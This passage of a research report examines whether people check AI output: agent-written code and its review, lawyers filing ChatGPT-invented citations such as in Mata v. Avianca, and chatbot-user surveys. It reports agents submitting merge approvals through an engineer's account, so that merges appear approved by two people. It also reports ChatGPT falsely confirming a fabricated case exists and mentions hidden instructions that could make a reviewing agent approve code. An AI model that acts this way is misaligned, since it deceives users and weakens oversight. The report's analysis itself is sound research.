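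The results for Devin, an agent that works largely on its own, depend on the method. When each line counted as an independent observation, 15 of 22 versions of the comparison across projects showed that people changed Devin's code sooner than human code. Counting lines this way makes the evidence look far stronger than it is, because a single commit that reorganises a folder can change thousands of them at once. When Rahman and colleagues allowed for lines from the same project having similar outcomes, only three of the 22 versions still showed the difference, no more than after they shuffled the labels at random. No version detected a difference within projects.

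The results were more consistent for agents that work under a developer's supervision, mostly GitHub Copilot. Their code tended to last longer than human code, and the choice of method changed the size of this effect but almost never its direction. Code can last because it is right, because nobody uses it, or because nobody understands it well enough to change it. A survival curve looks the same in each case, so these results don't establish that supervision made the code last. SWE-chat calls for similar caution because its rates also count lines, and about 16% of its sessions come from Entire.io's own project.

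### What developers say they do

Traces in the code are ambiguous, so asking developers directly is useful despite the weaknesses of self-reports. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 people who use coding agents about how they review agent-written code. The most common method, reported by 63%, was comparing the code with the requirements, which a developer can do by running the program without reading the code. Fewer said they inspect diffs (56%) or try to understand the approach behind the changes (53%). Only 38% said they rely on automated tests, 21% on another developer and 12% on another AI tool.

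About half of the respondents (52%) said they carefully review most or all of the code, but 69% agreed that line-by-line review cannot keep up with the code that agents produce. Half said they sometimes approve code they don't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Developers may still run good tests on such code, but they seem unlikely to find a subtle fault by reading it.

How carefully developers review code is also a poor guide to how carefully they check the actions an agent takes while working, such as running commands or opening files. Wu and colleagues asked about seven types of action. Among developers who carefully review most or all code, 61% often approve at least one type without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This measure is easy to meet, because one type out of seven is enough and some actions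 are harmless. Still, an organisation can't assume that a developer who reviews code thoroughly also reads permission prompts.

These percentages come from volunteers. Wu and colleagues recruited them in August and September 2026 through social media posts and referrals, mainly on LinkedIn, and through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies. Participants could receive six dollars. The researchers kept 203 of 583 submissions. They removed 251 social media submissions that were completed in under 13 minutes, and others that were duplicates, failed attention checks or came from self-declared bots. This filtering was necessary, but it may have removed some honest people who read quickly and kept some fake responses. Almost two-thirds of the respondents lived in the United States, and Wu and colleagues do not claim that the results hold for developers in general.

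A larger survey has become the usual source for the claim that developers don't check. Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026) gathered 1,149 responses in October 2025. It reports that 96% of developers don't fully trust AI-generated code to be correct and that only 48% always check it before committing. Sonar sells SonarQube, a product that checks code automatically, and the report ends with a chapter promoting it, so the company gains if readers conclude that developers trust too little and check too little. But Sonar also published the distribution of answers, which is much less dramatic than the headline figures.

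Of the developers surveyed, 48% completely agreed with the statement "I always check my AI-generated or assisted code before committing it", 27% somewhat agreed, and the rest were neutral or disagreed. Someone who somewhat agreed presumably checks most of the time, and even someone who disagreed may check often. ITPro's *So much for 'trust but verify'* claimed in its headline that nearly half of developers "don't check" AI-generated code, which the survey does not show. The 96% figure is also easy to misread, because it includes every respondent who did not completely agree that AI code is correct.

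The survey may also overstate checking, because respondents decided for themselves what counted as a check, which could include a glance. It is weak evidence about agents. Only 25% of respondents used them regularly at the time, so most answers probably concern code from completion tools and chatbots.

In both surveys, roughly half of developers describe themselves as thorough. The true share is probably lower, since people tend to overstate their own diligence, but the reported share is too large to dismiss as pretence. Some of the other developers openly say they are not thorough. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) quotes the developer Peter Steinberger, who watches the agent's output stream past and sometimes looks at key parts, but says, "most code I don't read". He tests the program by hand and has other agents review the code.

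### What tests and colleagues catch

If the requester has not read the code, an automated test or a colleague may still catch a fault. Tests are good at catching changes that break working features, because they compare the program's behaviour with results that somebody wrote down beforehand. They are much weaker on requirements that nobody wrote down. They are weaker still when the agent also writes the tests, because an agent that has misunderstood the task can write incorrect tests that its incorrect code passes. One of the two engineers Manji surveyed at Bashi AI checks the agent's tests in each review.

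Code can also pass a test by chance. The other engineer ran one agent-built change five times on a local machine and saw a test fail three times, although the project's automatic run had passed. The team fixed the problem before merging. Separately, a script at the company misread the test results and wrongly recorded four merges as having passed.

Many pull requests have no recorded review, whether an agent or a person wrote them. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) studied pull requests in popular public projects on GitHub and found no recorded review for 61% of the 33,596 that agents had written. But in projects that had pull requests from both agents and people, agents' pull requests lacked a review less often than people's (29% compared with 35%).

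Many of the reviews came only from AI tools. In those projects, at least one person took part in reviewing about 30% of agents' pull requests and 31% of people's, calculated from the reported counts. By this measure, human reviewers did not give agents' code less attention. However, about a quarter of the human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix something, compared with fewer than 2% on people's pull requests.

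These records don't reliably show whether a maintainer read the code. Duma and colleagues count a review when a maintainer types "lgtm" ("looks good to me") without reading, but not when a maintainer reads every line and merges without commenting. According to a study cited in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), the median pull request had no comments on specific lines, whether an agent or a person had written it. Another study, cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), examined 278,790 review conversations and found 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code. That could mean that reviewers took more care or that the code needed more repair.

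Even a formal approval may not come from a person. Bashi AI required every change to have an approval from an account other than the author's. In the first two weeks of strict enforcement, 263 merges into the main version met this rule. For 71 of them, the only valid approval was one that an agent had submitted through Manji's account. To an auditor reading the history, these merges would appear to have the agreement of two people. Manji had made some of the decisions personally and left others to the agents, but kept no record of which were which.

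The engineers also relied partly on agents when they approved changes. One said that review agents read the diff, run the tests and draft the review, and that the engineer then checks their findings and decides. When asked whether they read and understand every changed line, this engineer answered 3 out of 5 and the other answered 4. On 14 October, one engineer approved the eight connected pull requests that made up the 56-file restyling, all within ten minutes. Each approval included several sentences of written review. The engineer may have read the code earlier, or an agent may have done most of the reading.

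Both engineers nevertheless said their reviews were useful when they compared the change with something outside the diff, such as real data, repeated runs or extreme input values. They said review added little when they only read the diff or confirmed what the tests had already shown. The study had only two respondents, and both report to its author, so this is an illustration rather than a finding. But it suggests that a colleague may protect a project better by spending ten minutes trying to break a change than by reading it for the same time.

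Adding reviewers helps less if they all miss the same faults. If tests stop half of the faults and a colleague stops 30% of the rest, 35% get through. This assumes the colleague is as good at finding the faults that tests miss as at finding the others, but the faults that tests miss are likely to be subtler. The colleague also often knows less than the requester about what the code was for.

### Is human code review still needed?

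*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, June 2026) argues that projects should stop requiring people to review routine changes. The paper bases its argument on existing work rather than a new study. It identifies four purposes of review: finding defects, enforcing conventions, spreading knowledge in a team and keeping the team aware of changes. Monperrus argues that agents can now serve all four at lower cost, since they can consult the whole project, run the tests and fix the problems they find at any hour.

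In the second step, Monperrus argues that having agents write code and people review it is a dead end. Agents' code looks right even when it is wrong, so people approve it when the tests pass rather than spend the time real scrutiny would take. Agents also keep producing more code, while people can review only as much as before. Finally, human reviewers add less as agents find more of the faults, but review still takes them as much time, and developers in large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on it. Monperrus would let a separate agent review each change and keep people for high-risk changes, major design decisions and code for which the law requires a responsible person.

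The claim about ability is plausible, though the paper's main evidence for it is indirect. Agents solve more than 80% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test of fixing reported problems in real software, but finding an unsuspected fault is a different skill. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) gives more direct evidence. It announced a review agent that the company uses on nearly all its own pull requests. The share that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%, and engineers marked fewer than 1% of the agent's findings as incorrect. In one case the agent flagged a one-line change that would have broken the login to a service, and the engineer said they would not have noticed the problem.

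Those figures come from a product announcement, and they measure false alarms, not how many faults an agent and its reviewer both miss. They support the view that agents notice things people skim past, and models have improved since March. Monperrus accepts that a model reviewing code may overlook the same mistakes it makes when writing it, and recommends several independent reviewers based on different models. He also concedes that an attacker could hide instructions in the code to make a reviewing agent approve it, and that nobody has a complete defence against this.

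The paper offers less evidence on whether people still read the code. Monperrus claims that human reviews of agent code become rubber stamps, but supports this with a 2015 paper about code review at Microsoft, published years before coding agents existed. The newer evidence is more mixed. Anthropic reports that many pull requests get "skims rather than deep reads". Half of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues admit to approving code they don't fully understand, but half also say they review most of the agents' code carefully.

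If Monperrus is right on every point, humans do not need to read most code, but that would not show that anyone does read it. If anything, the argument counts against assuming that requesters read the code they keep, because it relies partly on their not reading it and gives them a good reason to stop.

At least one team has officially made human code review optional. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a group at OpenAI that built an internal product without writing any code by hand. The team began with three engineers and merged about 1,500 pull requests in five months, and the project grew to roughly a million lines. At the reported pace of 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day, each engineer would have had to read more than 2,000 new lines daily to keep up. Agents do almost all of the reviewing, while the engineers write acceptance criteria, check outcomes and build automatic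 rules that the code must satisfy. Lopopolo warns that the approach depends heavily on this tooling, so a team that drops human review without building it would have neither people nor automatic rules to check its code.

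## Court filings with invented citations, from Mata v. Avianca to 2026

Lawyers have filed court papers citing decisions that AI systems invented, even though they have stronger reasons to check AI outputs than most programmers do. The lawyer who signs a filing is personally responsible for its contents, and the other side has a strong incentive to look for errors. In the United States, lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier court decisions, which anyone with access to a legal database can look up in a minute or two. Judges' orders in the cases involving invented citations often describe what each person did before the filing, based partly on sworn testimony.

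Invented court decisions are unusually easy to catch. Someone who looks one up finds nothing, or finds a different case in its place, so nearly everyone who looks should catch it. By contrast, a programmer can read faulty code closely and still miss the fault. When an invented decision reaches a court, the most likely explanation is that nobody looked it up. Most other records of failure don't show whether people skipped the check or did it badly.

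### How the fake cases in Mata v. Avianca got through

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. In January 2023 Avianca asked a federal court in New York to dismiss the claim, arguing that he had brought it too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit. He had practised for about 30 years, but only in state courts, and his firm's research service gave him limited access to federal decisions.

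The lawyer Steven Schwartz turned to ChatGPT, which he had never used before and took for a kind of super search engine. In his sanctions opinion in *Mata v. Avianca*, dated 22 June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel reconstructed the exchange from the chat history and the lawyers' testimony. Schwartz asked ChatGPT to argue his side, then to provide case law, then to show him more cases. It generated summaries and excerpts of decisions that did not exist, including "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines".

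Schwartz did some checking. He found two of ChatGPT's cases in his firm's research service, but he could not find the full text of "Varghese" and cited it anyway. He testified that he had thought the case might be unpublished or hard to get, because it had not occurred to him that ChatGPT could make one up. His testimony suggests that he searched for the case before first citing it, though Castel notes that he may have meant a search some weeks later.

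Schwartz had asked ChatGPT for the cases and had not established that they existed. He was not admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing on 1 March 2023, declaring under penalty of perjury that it was true. LoDuca testified that he had read it for "flow" and major grammatical errors. He opened none of the cases and, as far as the evidence shows, asked nothing about the research, because he trusted Schwartz, a colleague of more than 25 years.

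In their reply on 15 March, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases, and listed seven by name. LoDuca forwarded the reply to Schwartz without reading it. Schwartz read it but did not tell LoDuca what it contained, and neither withdrew their filing.

The court then searched for the cases itself, also without success, and on 11 and 12 April Castel ordered LoDuca to produce copies of nine decisions. LoDuca got more time by falsely saying that he was on vacation, when it was Schwartz who was away. On 25 April LoDuca signed an affidavit that Schwartz had prepared. He attached excerpts of eight decisions and stated that he could not locate the ninth. Castel observed that even the opening passages of "Varghese" made no sense. They begin with a claim over the death of George Scaria Varghese, then turn to the complaint of Anish Varghese, whose flight was overbooked.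 LoDuca noticed that the texts were incomplete but assumed they were the best Schwartz could find.

Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether "Varghese" was a real case, and it replied that the case existed and was available on the major legal databases. He first told the court that this answer had falsely reassured him, and later that it had confirmed his suspicions. On 25 May, three weeks after Castel raised the possibility of sanctions, he admitted that ChatGPT had supplied the cases.

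Castel found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith and imposed a $5,000 penalty on them and their firm jointly. They also had to write to their client and to each judge ChatGPT had named as an author of a fake opinion. Castel explained that a poor inquiry might only have been unreasonable, but LoDuca had made no inquiry, and Schwartz had avoided confirming what he had strong reason to suspect. He wrote that the record would have looked quite different if they had come clean soon after Avianca's reply. The finding of bad faith therefore rests partly on their failure to check the cases and partly on the ten weeks in which they stood by them.

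Even people who had been warned about the fake cases missed them. The lawyers who defended Schwartz and the firm listed three of the invented cases as authorities in the first version of their brief, though they soon corrected it. Castel attached one, "Varghese", to his opinion as an example. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), the two main legal databases, Westlaw and Lexis, at first reproduced the text of "Varghese" with working links, as if it were ordinary case law, and took several days to remove it.

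### What the record since 2023 contains

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, began collecting such cases in April 2025 because he could find little data on how common they were. His public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists decisions in which a court discusses AI use in more than a passing reference and finds or implies that someone relied on invented material. It also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed, a choice he describes as a judgement call. Each entry is a court decision, which may record only a warning, so one lawsuit can have several entries. The database omits fake citations that no judge wrote about.

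On 10 October 2026 the database had 2,184 entries. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the file two days later and counted the American entries.

| Entries in October 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| All countries | 2,184 |
| United States | 1,492 |
| United States, people without a lawyer | 885 |
| United States, lawyers | 587 |
| Lawyers, decisions from 2023 | 4 |
| Lawyers, decisions from 2024 | 14 |
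| Lawyers, decisions from 2025 | 207 |
| Lawyers, decisions from 2026 so far | 361 |

The yearly figures are consistent with other counts from the same database. In February 2026, Jennifer Walker Elrod, chief judge of a federal appeals court in the South, cited its count of 239 American cases involving lawyers in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (Elrod, 2026). Vaquill later counted 225 up to the end of 2025. By late November the worldwide total had reached 2,334, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

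People representing themselves account for 59% of the American entries, and Vaquill found a professional sanction recorded in only 116 of the 587 that involve lawyers, so the entries are not a list of lawyers punished by courts. Somebody without a lawyer usually asks the chatbot, reads the answer and signs the filing alone. They may not know how to look up a decision or what a real one looks like. Their cases are evidence about how ordinary people use chatbots when the stakes are high, but they shouldn't count against the legal profession.

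The record is also probably less complete for state courts than for federal courts. Westlaw and Lexis now attach a warning to decisions that discuss suspected AI inventions, which provides two counts separate from Charlotin's. In early June 2026, UNC Law Library found 645 federal decisions with the warning on Westlaw and 673 on Lexis, while Charlotin had about 720. For state courts, the counts were 152 on Westlaw, 216 on Lexis and about 340 from Charlotin. The three counts roughly agree for federal courts, where records are easier to search, but the largest state count is more than twice the smallest. State courts handle most American litigation, so all three counts probably omit many cases.

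### The reasons lawyers give

Lawyers caught filing invented citations usually have to explain themselves in writing. In September 2025, the technology news site 404 Media used Charlotin's database to find such explanations and published a selection in *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It*. Most of the reasons involved ignorance, haste, delegation or trust in a second AI tool, and many lawyers gave more than one.

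Some lawyers said they had not known that AI systems invent sources. A California lawyer who had used four chatbots gave this as his reason for not checking quotations against more reliable sources, and an appeals court fined him $10,000. The excuse was believable when Schwartz made it in early 2023, but it has become less so with every reported case. Elrod wrote in 2026 that ignorance of the risk was certainly no longer an excuse.

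Other lawyers said they had run out of time. An Indiana lawyer with three days to file a brief did not carefully review his paralegal's draft. Lawyers in Michigan said they normally verified everything but had failed to do so one evening, when their internet connection failed shortly before a midnight deadline and they still had about 1,500 pages of exhibits to file. If that is true, whether lawyers check a filing depends on the deadline as well as on their usual habits.

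The most common explanation, given by at least seven of the 18 lawyers, was that somebody else had drafted the filing or found the citations. A Florida lawyer handling an appeal for free hired a paralegal to help write the brief, then read and filed the draft without opening any of the cases in it. An Arizona lawyer said the firm had relied on an experienced brief writer's professionalism and past performance, much as LoDuca had relied on Schwartz. Some of these lawyers also said they had not known anyone had used AI. A lawyer who checks citations only when AI was involved will miss the fakes in a draft that appears to be a colleague's own work.

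A few lawyers had relied on one AI tool to check or correct another. A Louisiana lawyer verified her citations with Westlaw Precision and told the court she had since learned that it included AI-assisted research. In Washington, D.C., a lawyer took citations from Lexis's AI product without double-checking them, then ran the brief through AI editing software. The lawyer said that quotations had been added without the lawyer's knowledge. If editing software can add quotations, a check made before the final edit does not cover the version filed.

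These accounts come from people trying to limit their punishment. A lawyer who might be accused of deceiving the court has good reason to blame carelessness, illness or a bad assistant instead, so the accounts are weak evidence of how common each cause is. The claim that nobody opened the cited decisions is more believable, because anyone who had tried would have found that some did not exist.

### Three appeals courts on who must read the cases

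By 2026, federal appeals courts were considering who should have checked a filing. In *Fletcher*, the lawyer Heather Hersh appealed against an order that penalised her colleague for failing to investigate a client's claims before suing. The court found 16 fabricated quotations in her reply brief and five other serious misstatements. Most of the quotations were attributed to real decisions, so a person could detect them only by looking for the quoted words in the decisions, not by searching for the case names.

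The judges asked Hersh how she had verified the brief. She answered that she had relied on publicly available versions of the cases, and later said she had used AI only to organise her arguments and break up long paragraphs. The judges could not find the quotations in the online summaries she said had misled her. She never described any steps to check the brief's assertions, so they concluded that she had taken none and ordered her to pay $2,500.

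In April 2026, another appeals court decided *United States v. Farris*, which involved a tool made for lawyers. According to Vaquill, counsel admitted using CoCounsel, an AI product from the company behind Westlaw, and the court warned that the risk remains even when trusted legal technology providers sponsor a tool. Tests in 2024 found errors in 17% to 33% of the answers from specialist legal tools. Those tools have surely improved since then, but a familiar brand gives lawyers a reason not to check any of the answers, including those that are still wrong.

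The Ninth Circuit's *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), an order of 3 June from the federal appeals court for the western states, concerns an opening brief that cited two nonexistent decisions. The brief came from Sethi Law Group, an immigration practice in California that employed unlicensed law graduates to write its legal arguments. The firm said that it banned AI and required these writers to check their own citations. Mike Sethi, whose name was on the briefs, reviewed the drafts, but he and his colleague William Rounds told the court that they "do not normally vet citations" when doing so.

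Rounds came across the two fakes while preparing to argue the case. Sethi then asked the court to correct them as typographical errors and offered two real decisions with similar names, which did not support his points either. In court, Rounds denied three times that anyone had used AI, then conceded that it was possible. Rounds and Sethi later said they had not suspected it because the firm banned AI. The judges did not believe them, but a ban could keep a more honest lawyer from suspecting AI use, because it gives the lawyer who signs a reason to think no special check is necessary. It also gives assistants a reason to hide their use of AI.

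The Ninth Circuit held that using AI breaks no rule and that the violation occurs when a lawyer signs and files the document. Whoever signs must have read the cited decisions, whether an assistant, a colleague or an AI system found them. This puts the whole duty on one identifiable person, but it doesn't ensure that the signer has time to read them. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports a Delaware case in which a local lawyer said he had received the filing at the last minute. He still took responsibility for its errors, and the judge fined only the other two lawyers.

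### Why the cases do not give a rate

The database shows that lawyers sometimes file papers without checking them, even when their careers are at risk. Like other records of failure, it can't show how often this happens, and the number of filings that lawyers prepare with AI is unknown.

Very different checking rates could produce the same record. Suppose AI tools had put invented citations into a hypothetical 100,000 draft filings by American lawyers. If the lawyers caught 99% of these filings, 1,000 would reach the courts, and judges would have to discuss 60% of those in writing to produce roughly the number of entries in the database. If the lawyers caught only 40%, 60,000 would reach the courts, and judges would have to discuss only 1%.

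Some evidence suggests that courts and opponents miss many invented citations. In *LNU*, the government's lawyers did not mention the invented cases in their answer. When the Ninth Circuit's judges grew suspicious and looked at other briefs Sethi had filed, they found five more citations to nonexistent cases in two pending appeals, including one that had also appeared in the first brief.

Opponents may also be relying on AI. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a fee dispute in Mississippi, both sides cited cases that AI had invented, and in June 2026 the judge removed all four lawyers, according to the law firm Steptoe. Charlotin's list also includes a decision from the High Court of Andhra Pradesh, in India, for which he identifies a judge as the AI user and counts four fabricated cases.

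Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* (2026), a guide from a company that sells software to law firms, counts about 955 documented incidents in roughly 40 million American cases since January 2023, or one in 42,000. That figure understates the rate for AI-assisted briefs, possibly by a very large factor, because many of the cases never involved a brief that cited precedents, many of the briefs were written without AI, and the count leaves out incidents that nobody caught.

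Looking up every citation in a random sample of filings would give a much better estimate of how many invented citations reach the courts. Software could do most of the checking. Charlotin has built a reference checker and ran it on a filing in *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, in which a Kansas court had warned a man without a lawyer but had not determined whether his brief contained fabrications. The program found at least two, along with several misrepresentations of real material. Such a sample would not show how many lawyers check their citations, because an unchecked brief can still be accurate. To measure that, researchers would also need the drafts or a log of which decisions the lawyer opened.

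### Whether these lawyers are outliers

Charlotin told Robert that there are not that many cases, all things considered. Burton's *AI Hallucinations Dominate as the Key Challenge in Legal Cases* quotes an earlier interview in which he said that most are simple mistakes but that many involve "sloppy lawyers" who would once have got away with it. On this view, AI has mainly exposed people who never read the cases they cited. Before AI, though, a lawyer who copied citations unread from an old brief was at least copying real ones.

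Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, reviewed 114 American decisions involving lawyers, dated from June 2023 to early October 2025, and looked up the lawyers' firms. Half of the 129 firms and offices were solo practices, and another 39.5% had between two and 25 lawyers. Five lawyers appeared in more than one case, including one who appeared in four within 30 days.

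Pfefferkorn interprets the pattern more kindly, as a sign of overwork in offices with little support. It could also partly reflect the makeup of the American legal profession. Small and solo practices dominate it, so they would account for many of the cases even if lawyers everywhere checked equally often. Large firms may have staff who catch fake citations before filing, but the list also includes two firms with more than 1,000 lawyers each.

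Lawyers outside the database don't necessarily check AI outputs, even if those in it are unusually careless. A lawyer appears in it only if the AI tool invents something, the lawyer fails to catch it, and somebody else notices. A lawyer who never opens a cited case but uses a tool that rarely invents one may never appear. A sanctioned lawyer in Hawaii told 404 Media that nearly all lawyers use AI to some degree and that it only becomes a problem when they are caught. The lawyer had an obvious interest in saying so, but nothing in the database contradicts the claim.

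The outlier view is therefore a reasonable account of who gets caught, and it may be right about the profession too. The cases more firmly support the narrower conclusion that professional duty, a personal signature and an opponent who will read the filing do not guarantee a check that takes minutes. It would be unwise to assume that people check where those pressures are absent.

### Whether penalties and certificates have changed behaviour

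Many people expected the embarrassment of *Mata* to make lawyers more careful. The software developer Simon Willison hoped in 2023 that the story would "inoculate" them against similar mistakes. Willison (2025) called that hope naive, because Charlotin's list had reached 116 cases in 12 countries, 20 of them from the month he was writing. The publicity may still have had some effect. Many more lawyers were using AI by then, and judges had learned what to look for, so the number of cases could have grown even if each lawyer had become more careful.

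The quarterly count has recently started to fall. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth, as of 23 November. Some of this decline is probably due to late reporting. At the end of 2025 the database held an estimated 712 decisions, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). If the quarterly figures go by decision date, subtracting them from the November total leaves 944 decisions from before 2026, so Charlotin must have added about 230 older decisions during the year. Similar additions could close much of the gap between the first and third quarters. The fourth quarter is on course for about 200 cases, a steeper drop, but the latest decisions are also the most likely to be missing.

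Even a real decline would not show that lawyers check more. Charlotin attributes it largely to better AI models and tools, which would put fewer invented cases before the courts even if lawyers' habits stayed the same. The remaining errors may also be harder to spot. Elrod and the Ninth Circuit's judges both describe a shift from nonexistent cases towards false quotations and real decisions that do not support the point they are cited for. An opponent can catch a nonexistent case by searching for its name in a database, but has to read a real one to find that it does not support the argument. Some of the decline could therefore come from errors that courts no longer notice.

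The penalties are usually modest. Vaquill found a dollar amount in 158 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, with a median of $3,000. The highest, in an Oregon case, was $110,204. These sums include awards of the other side's legal fees, which can be large because its lawyers have to check the citations that the filer didn't. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that in one New York case, a judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations. Publicity may hurt more than the fine. The Hawaii lawyer had to pay only $100, but said that a news story about it had been bad for business.

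Courts often impose the heaviest penalties for what lawyers do after they are caught. Sethi and Rounds each had to pay $2,500 and could not practise before the Ninth Circuit for six months. The judges tied the severity of these penalties to the lawyers' repeated false statements. Elrod wrote that Hersh would probably have received a lighter sanction if she had been more forthcoming, and Castel had said much the same in 2023. This gives lawyers a good reason to confess early, which limits the damage, but a weaker reason to look up the cited cases before filing, because a lawyer who expects to apologise promptly can expect a mild penalty.

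Even lawyers who have been warned themselves do not always change their conduct. In June 2025, a few months before she filed the brief in *Fletcher*, Hersh swore to another court that her firm had taken steps to reinforce diligence and candour. A judge there found that she had acted recklessly but imposed no fine. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* describes an appeal in which the opposing lawyer found six nonexistent cases in the opening brief. The lawyer responsible then cited more of them in further papers, including one that acknowledged "a serious error", bringing the total to 23. These are extreme cases, and lawyers who learned from a warning would not appear in records of repeated violations.

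Some courts have tried requiring lawyers to certify that they have checked their filings. Elrod's court considered requiring everyone filing a document to declare either that they had not used generative AI or that a human had checked the AI's text for accuracy. It decided against the rule after receiving 13 comments, many of which argued that existing rules already require accurate filings. In late May 2026, Florida's Supreme Court amended its rules to require verification in each filing that the legal authorities cited exist and that the citations are accurate. UNC Law Library sees the change as a sign of how much work fake citations have created for court staff.

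Existing rules treat a signature as a statement that the signer has made a reasonable inquiry, and LoDuca went further and declared his filing true under penalty of perjury. A lawyer who does that without reading the cases can also sign a certificate without reading them. Pfefferkorn expects some lawyers to certify that they understand the risk and then file fake citations anyway. A certificate could still help lawyers who forget the risk or don't know about it, because it would alert them just before they file. Researchers could test whether certificates help by comparing random samples of filings from before and after Florida's rule took effect, and from states without such a rule.

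Requiring the signer to handle a copy of each source is more promising, though equally untested. According to Charlotin, a federal judge in Montana ordered a man without a lawyer to file paper copies of every authority he cited. The Texas lawyer whose law clerk had used AI now requires staff to give him a printout of each case with the relevant passage marked. Nobody can print a nonexistent decision from a legal database, and a marked passage lets the signer compare the claim with the source in a few seconds. The printout has to come from the database, because when Castel ordered copies in *Mata*, he received excerpts that ChatGPT had written.

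## Everyday chatbot use in surveys and conversation logs

When someone asks a chatbot about a houseplant, a symptom or the wording of an email, usually nobody else checks the answer for mistakes. Errors that get through seldom leave a record, so researchers have mostly had to ask people whether they check. A few have instead watched people at work or analysed their chatbot conversations.

### How often people say they check

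For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) used the polling company YouGov to survey 1,000 American adults in May 2025 who used an AI system such as ChatGPT or Gemini at least once a month. Of these, 947 sometimes verified answers, 39 never did and 14 always did. The most common methods were looking up more information online, reviewing the chatbot's sources and reading what other people online had said. Few compared several chatbots or asked the chatbot how confident it was.

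Two other surveys produced quite different figures. Kelley and colleagues also surveyed Americans in May 2025, but let people describe in their own words whether, why and how they checked AI outputs, and got 890 usable answers. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, in the winter of 2024–25. Five of them did not use chatbots.

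| Survey | Users who answered | Always check | Check sometimes | Do not check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warren and colleagues | 1,000 | 1.4% | 94.7% | 3.9% (never) |
| Kelley and colleagues | 890 | 13% | 62% | 24% (rarely or never) |
| Ryser and colleagues | 187 | 38% | 51% | 11% (never) |

The share of people who always check ranges from 1.4% to 38%, probably in large part because the researchers counted different things. Warren and colleagues asked how often people took each of seven steps, such as discussing the topic with a friend or consulting an expert. Anyone who had ever taken one of these steps could count as verifying some of the time. "Always" probably meant taking every step every time, in which case someone who only looked up each answer online would not have qualified. Kelley and colleagues had to sort free-text answers, and 28% of people gave answers that amounted to "yes",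 which could mean every time or now and then. The table counts them under "sometimes".

The samples also differ. Ryser and colleagues recruited through their university, LinkedIn and email, and about a quarter of their participants were students, who have more reason than most to check what they hand in. The questionnaires may also have reminded people that AI makes mistakes. Ryser and colleagues showed participants an example of a hallucination, a plausible statement that the AI had made up, and two people wrote that it made them doubt answers they had already received. Kelley and colleagues asked two questions about AI mistakes before asking about checking.

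Ryser and colleagues also cite a study by the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG, in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying it. This could be consistent with the YouGov result, despite seeming to contradict it, if the 66% includes everyone who sometimes relies on unchecked output. A person who checks half of all answers could then count towards both figures.

None of these surveys gives a checking rate, because "some of the time" could mean one answer in 20 or 19 in 20. In all of them, though, most users see themselves as selective about checking. In the YouGov survey, people agreed slightly, on average, that they often double-check AI responses (3.41 on a scale from 1 to 5). They were almost neutral (3.12) about a nearly contradictory statement, that they don't fact-check unless the information seems obviously false.

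Trust is easier to survey than checking, but it is a poor measure of whether people check. In *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 British adults in December 2025 about use, trust and attitudes, but not about checking. Between 63% and 70% trusted chatbots' accuracy at least somewhat on subjects such as health, elections and the law, but some of them may do so because they have checked a few answers.

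### Why people skip the check

Respondents gave Kelley and colleagues several reasons for not checking chatbot answers. Some used chatbots only for entertainment or minor tasks. Others trusted the answers because earlier ones had been right or because they believed the model had access to the whole internet. Some had checked at first but stopped as they came to trust the tool. People also wanted to save time, and one respondent explained, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step".

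Most users think they can judge whether a chatbot's answers are accurate. In the YouGov survey, 95.4% were at least somewhat confident that they could evaluate a chatbot's accuracy, and people tended to disagree that they were unsure how to verify an answer (2.70 out of 5).

People can also avoid having to check a chatbot's output by not using it for tasks where they would need to. Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026), in *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*, interviewed 36 graduate students at an American university. Thirty-one described checking outputs against something other than an AI, and 12 compared different models. But 22 had stopped using AI for particular tasks. One no longer asked it for research papers because sorting out the fake ones took as long as a normal search. People may therefore still use chatbots for the tasks they think are safe to leave unchecked, so a low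 checking rate can partly reflect caution about what to ask.

### What prompts a check

People often say that they check when a mistake would matter. In the YouGov survey, 38.9% gave important or high-stakes subjects as a reason to double-check, and 52.2% wanted to be accurate before sharing information. A quarter of the participants in the study by Ryser and colleagues decided whether to check based on the likely consequences of an error. They tended to verify material for a university essay or for work, but not general knowledge or simple facts. Some of the people Kelley and colleagues surveyed checked because an error would embarrass them in front of a client or a reader.

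Checking more carefully when the stakes are high is a sensible use of limited time, since it targets the errors that would do most harm. It works only if people recognise the stakes when they read the answer. A person may ask about a medicine out of curiosity, leave the answer unchecked and remember it months later when they need the drug. Even people who recognise the stakes may not check. The lawyers who filed invented cases knew the stakes were high but still did not look the cases up.

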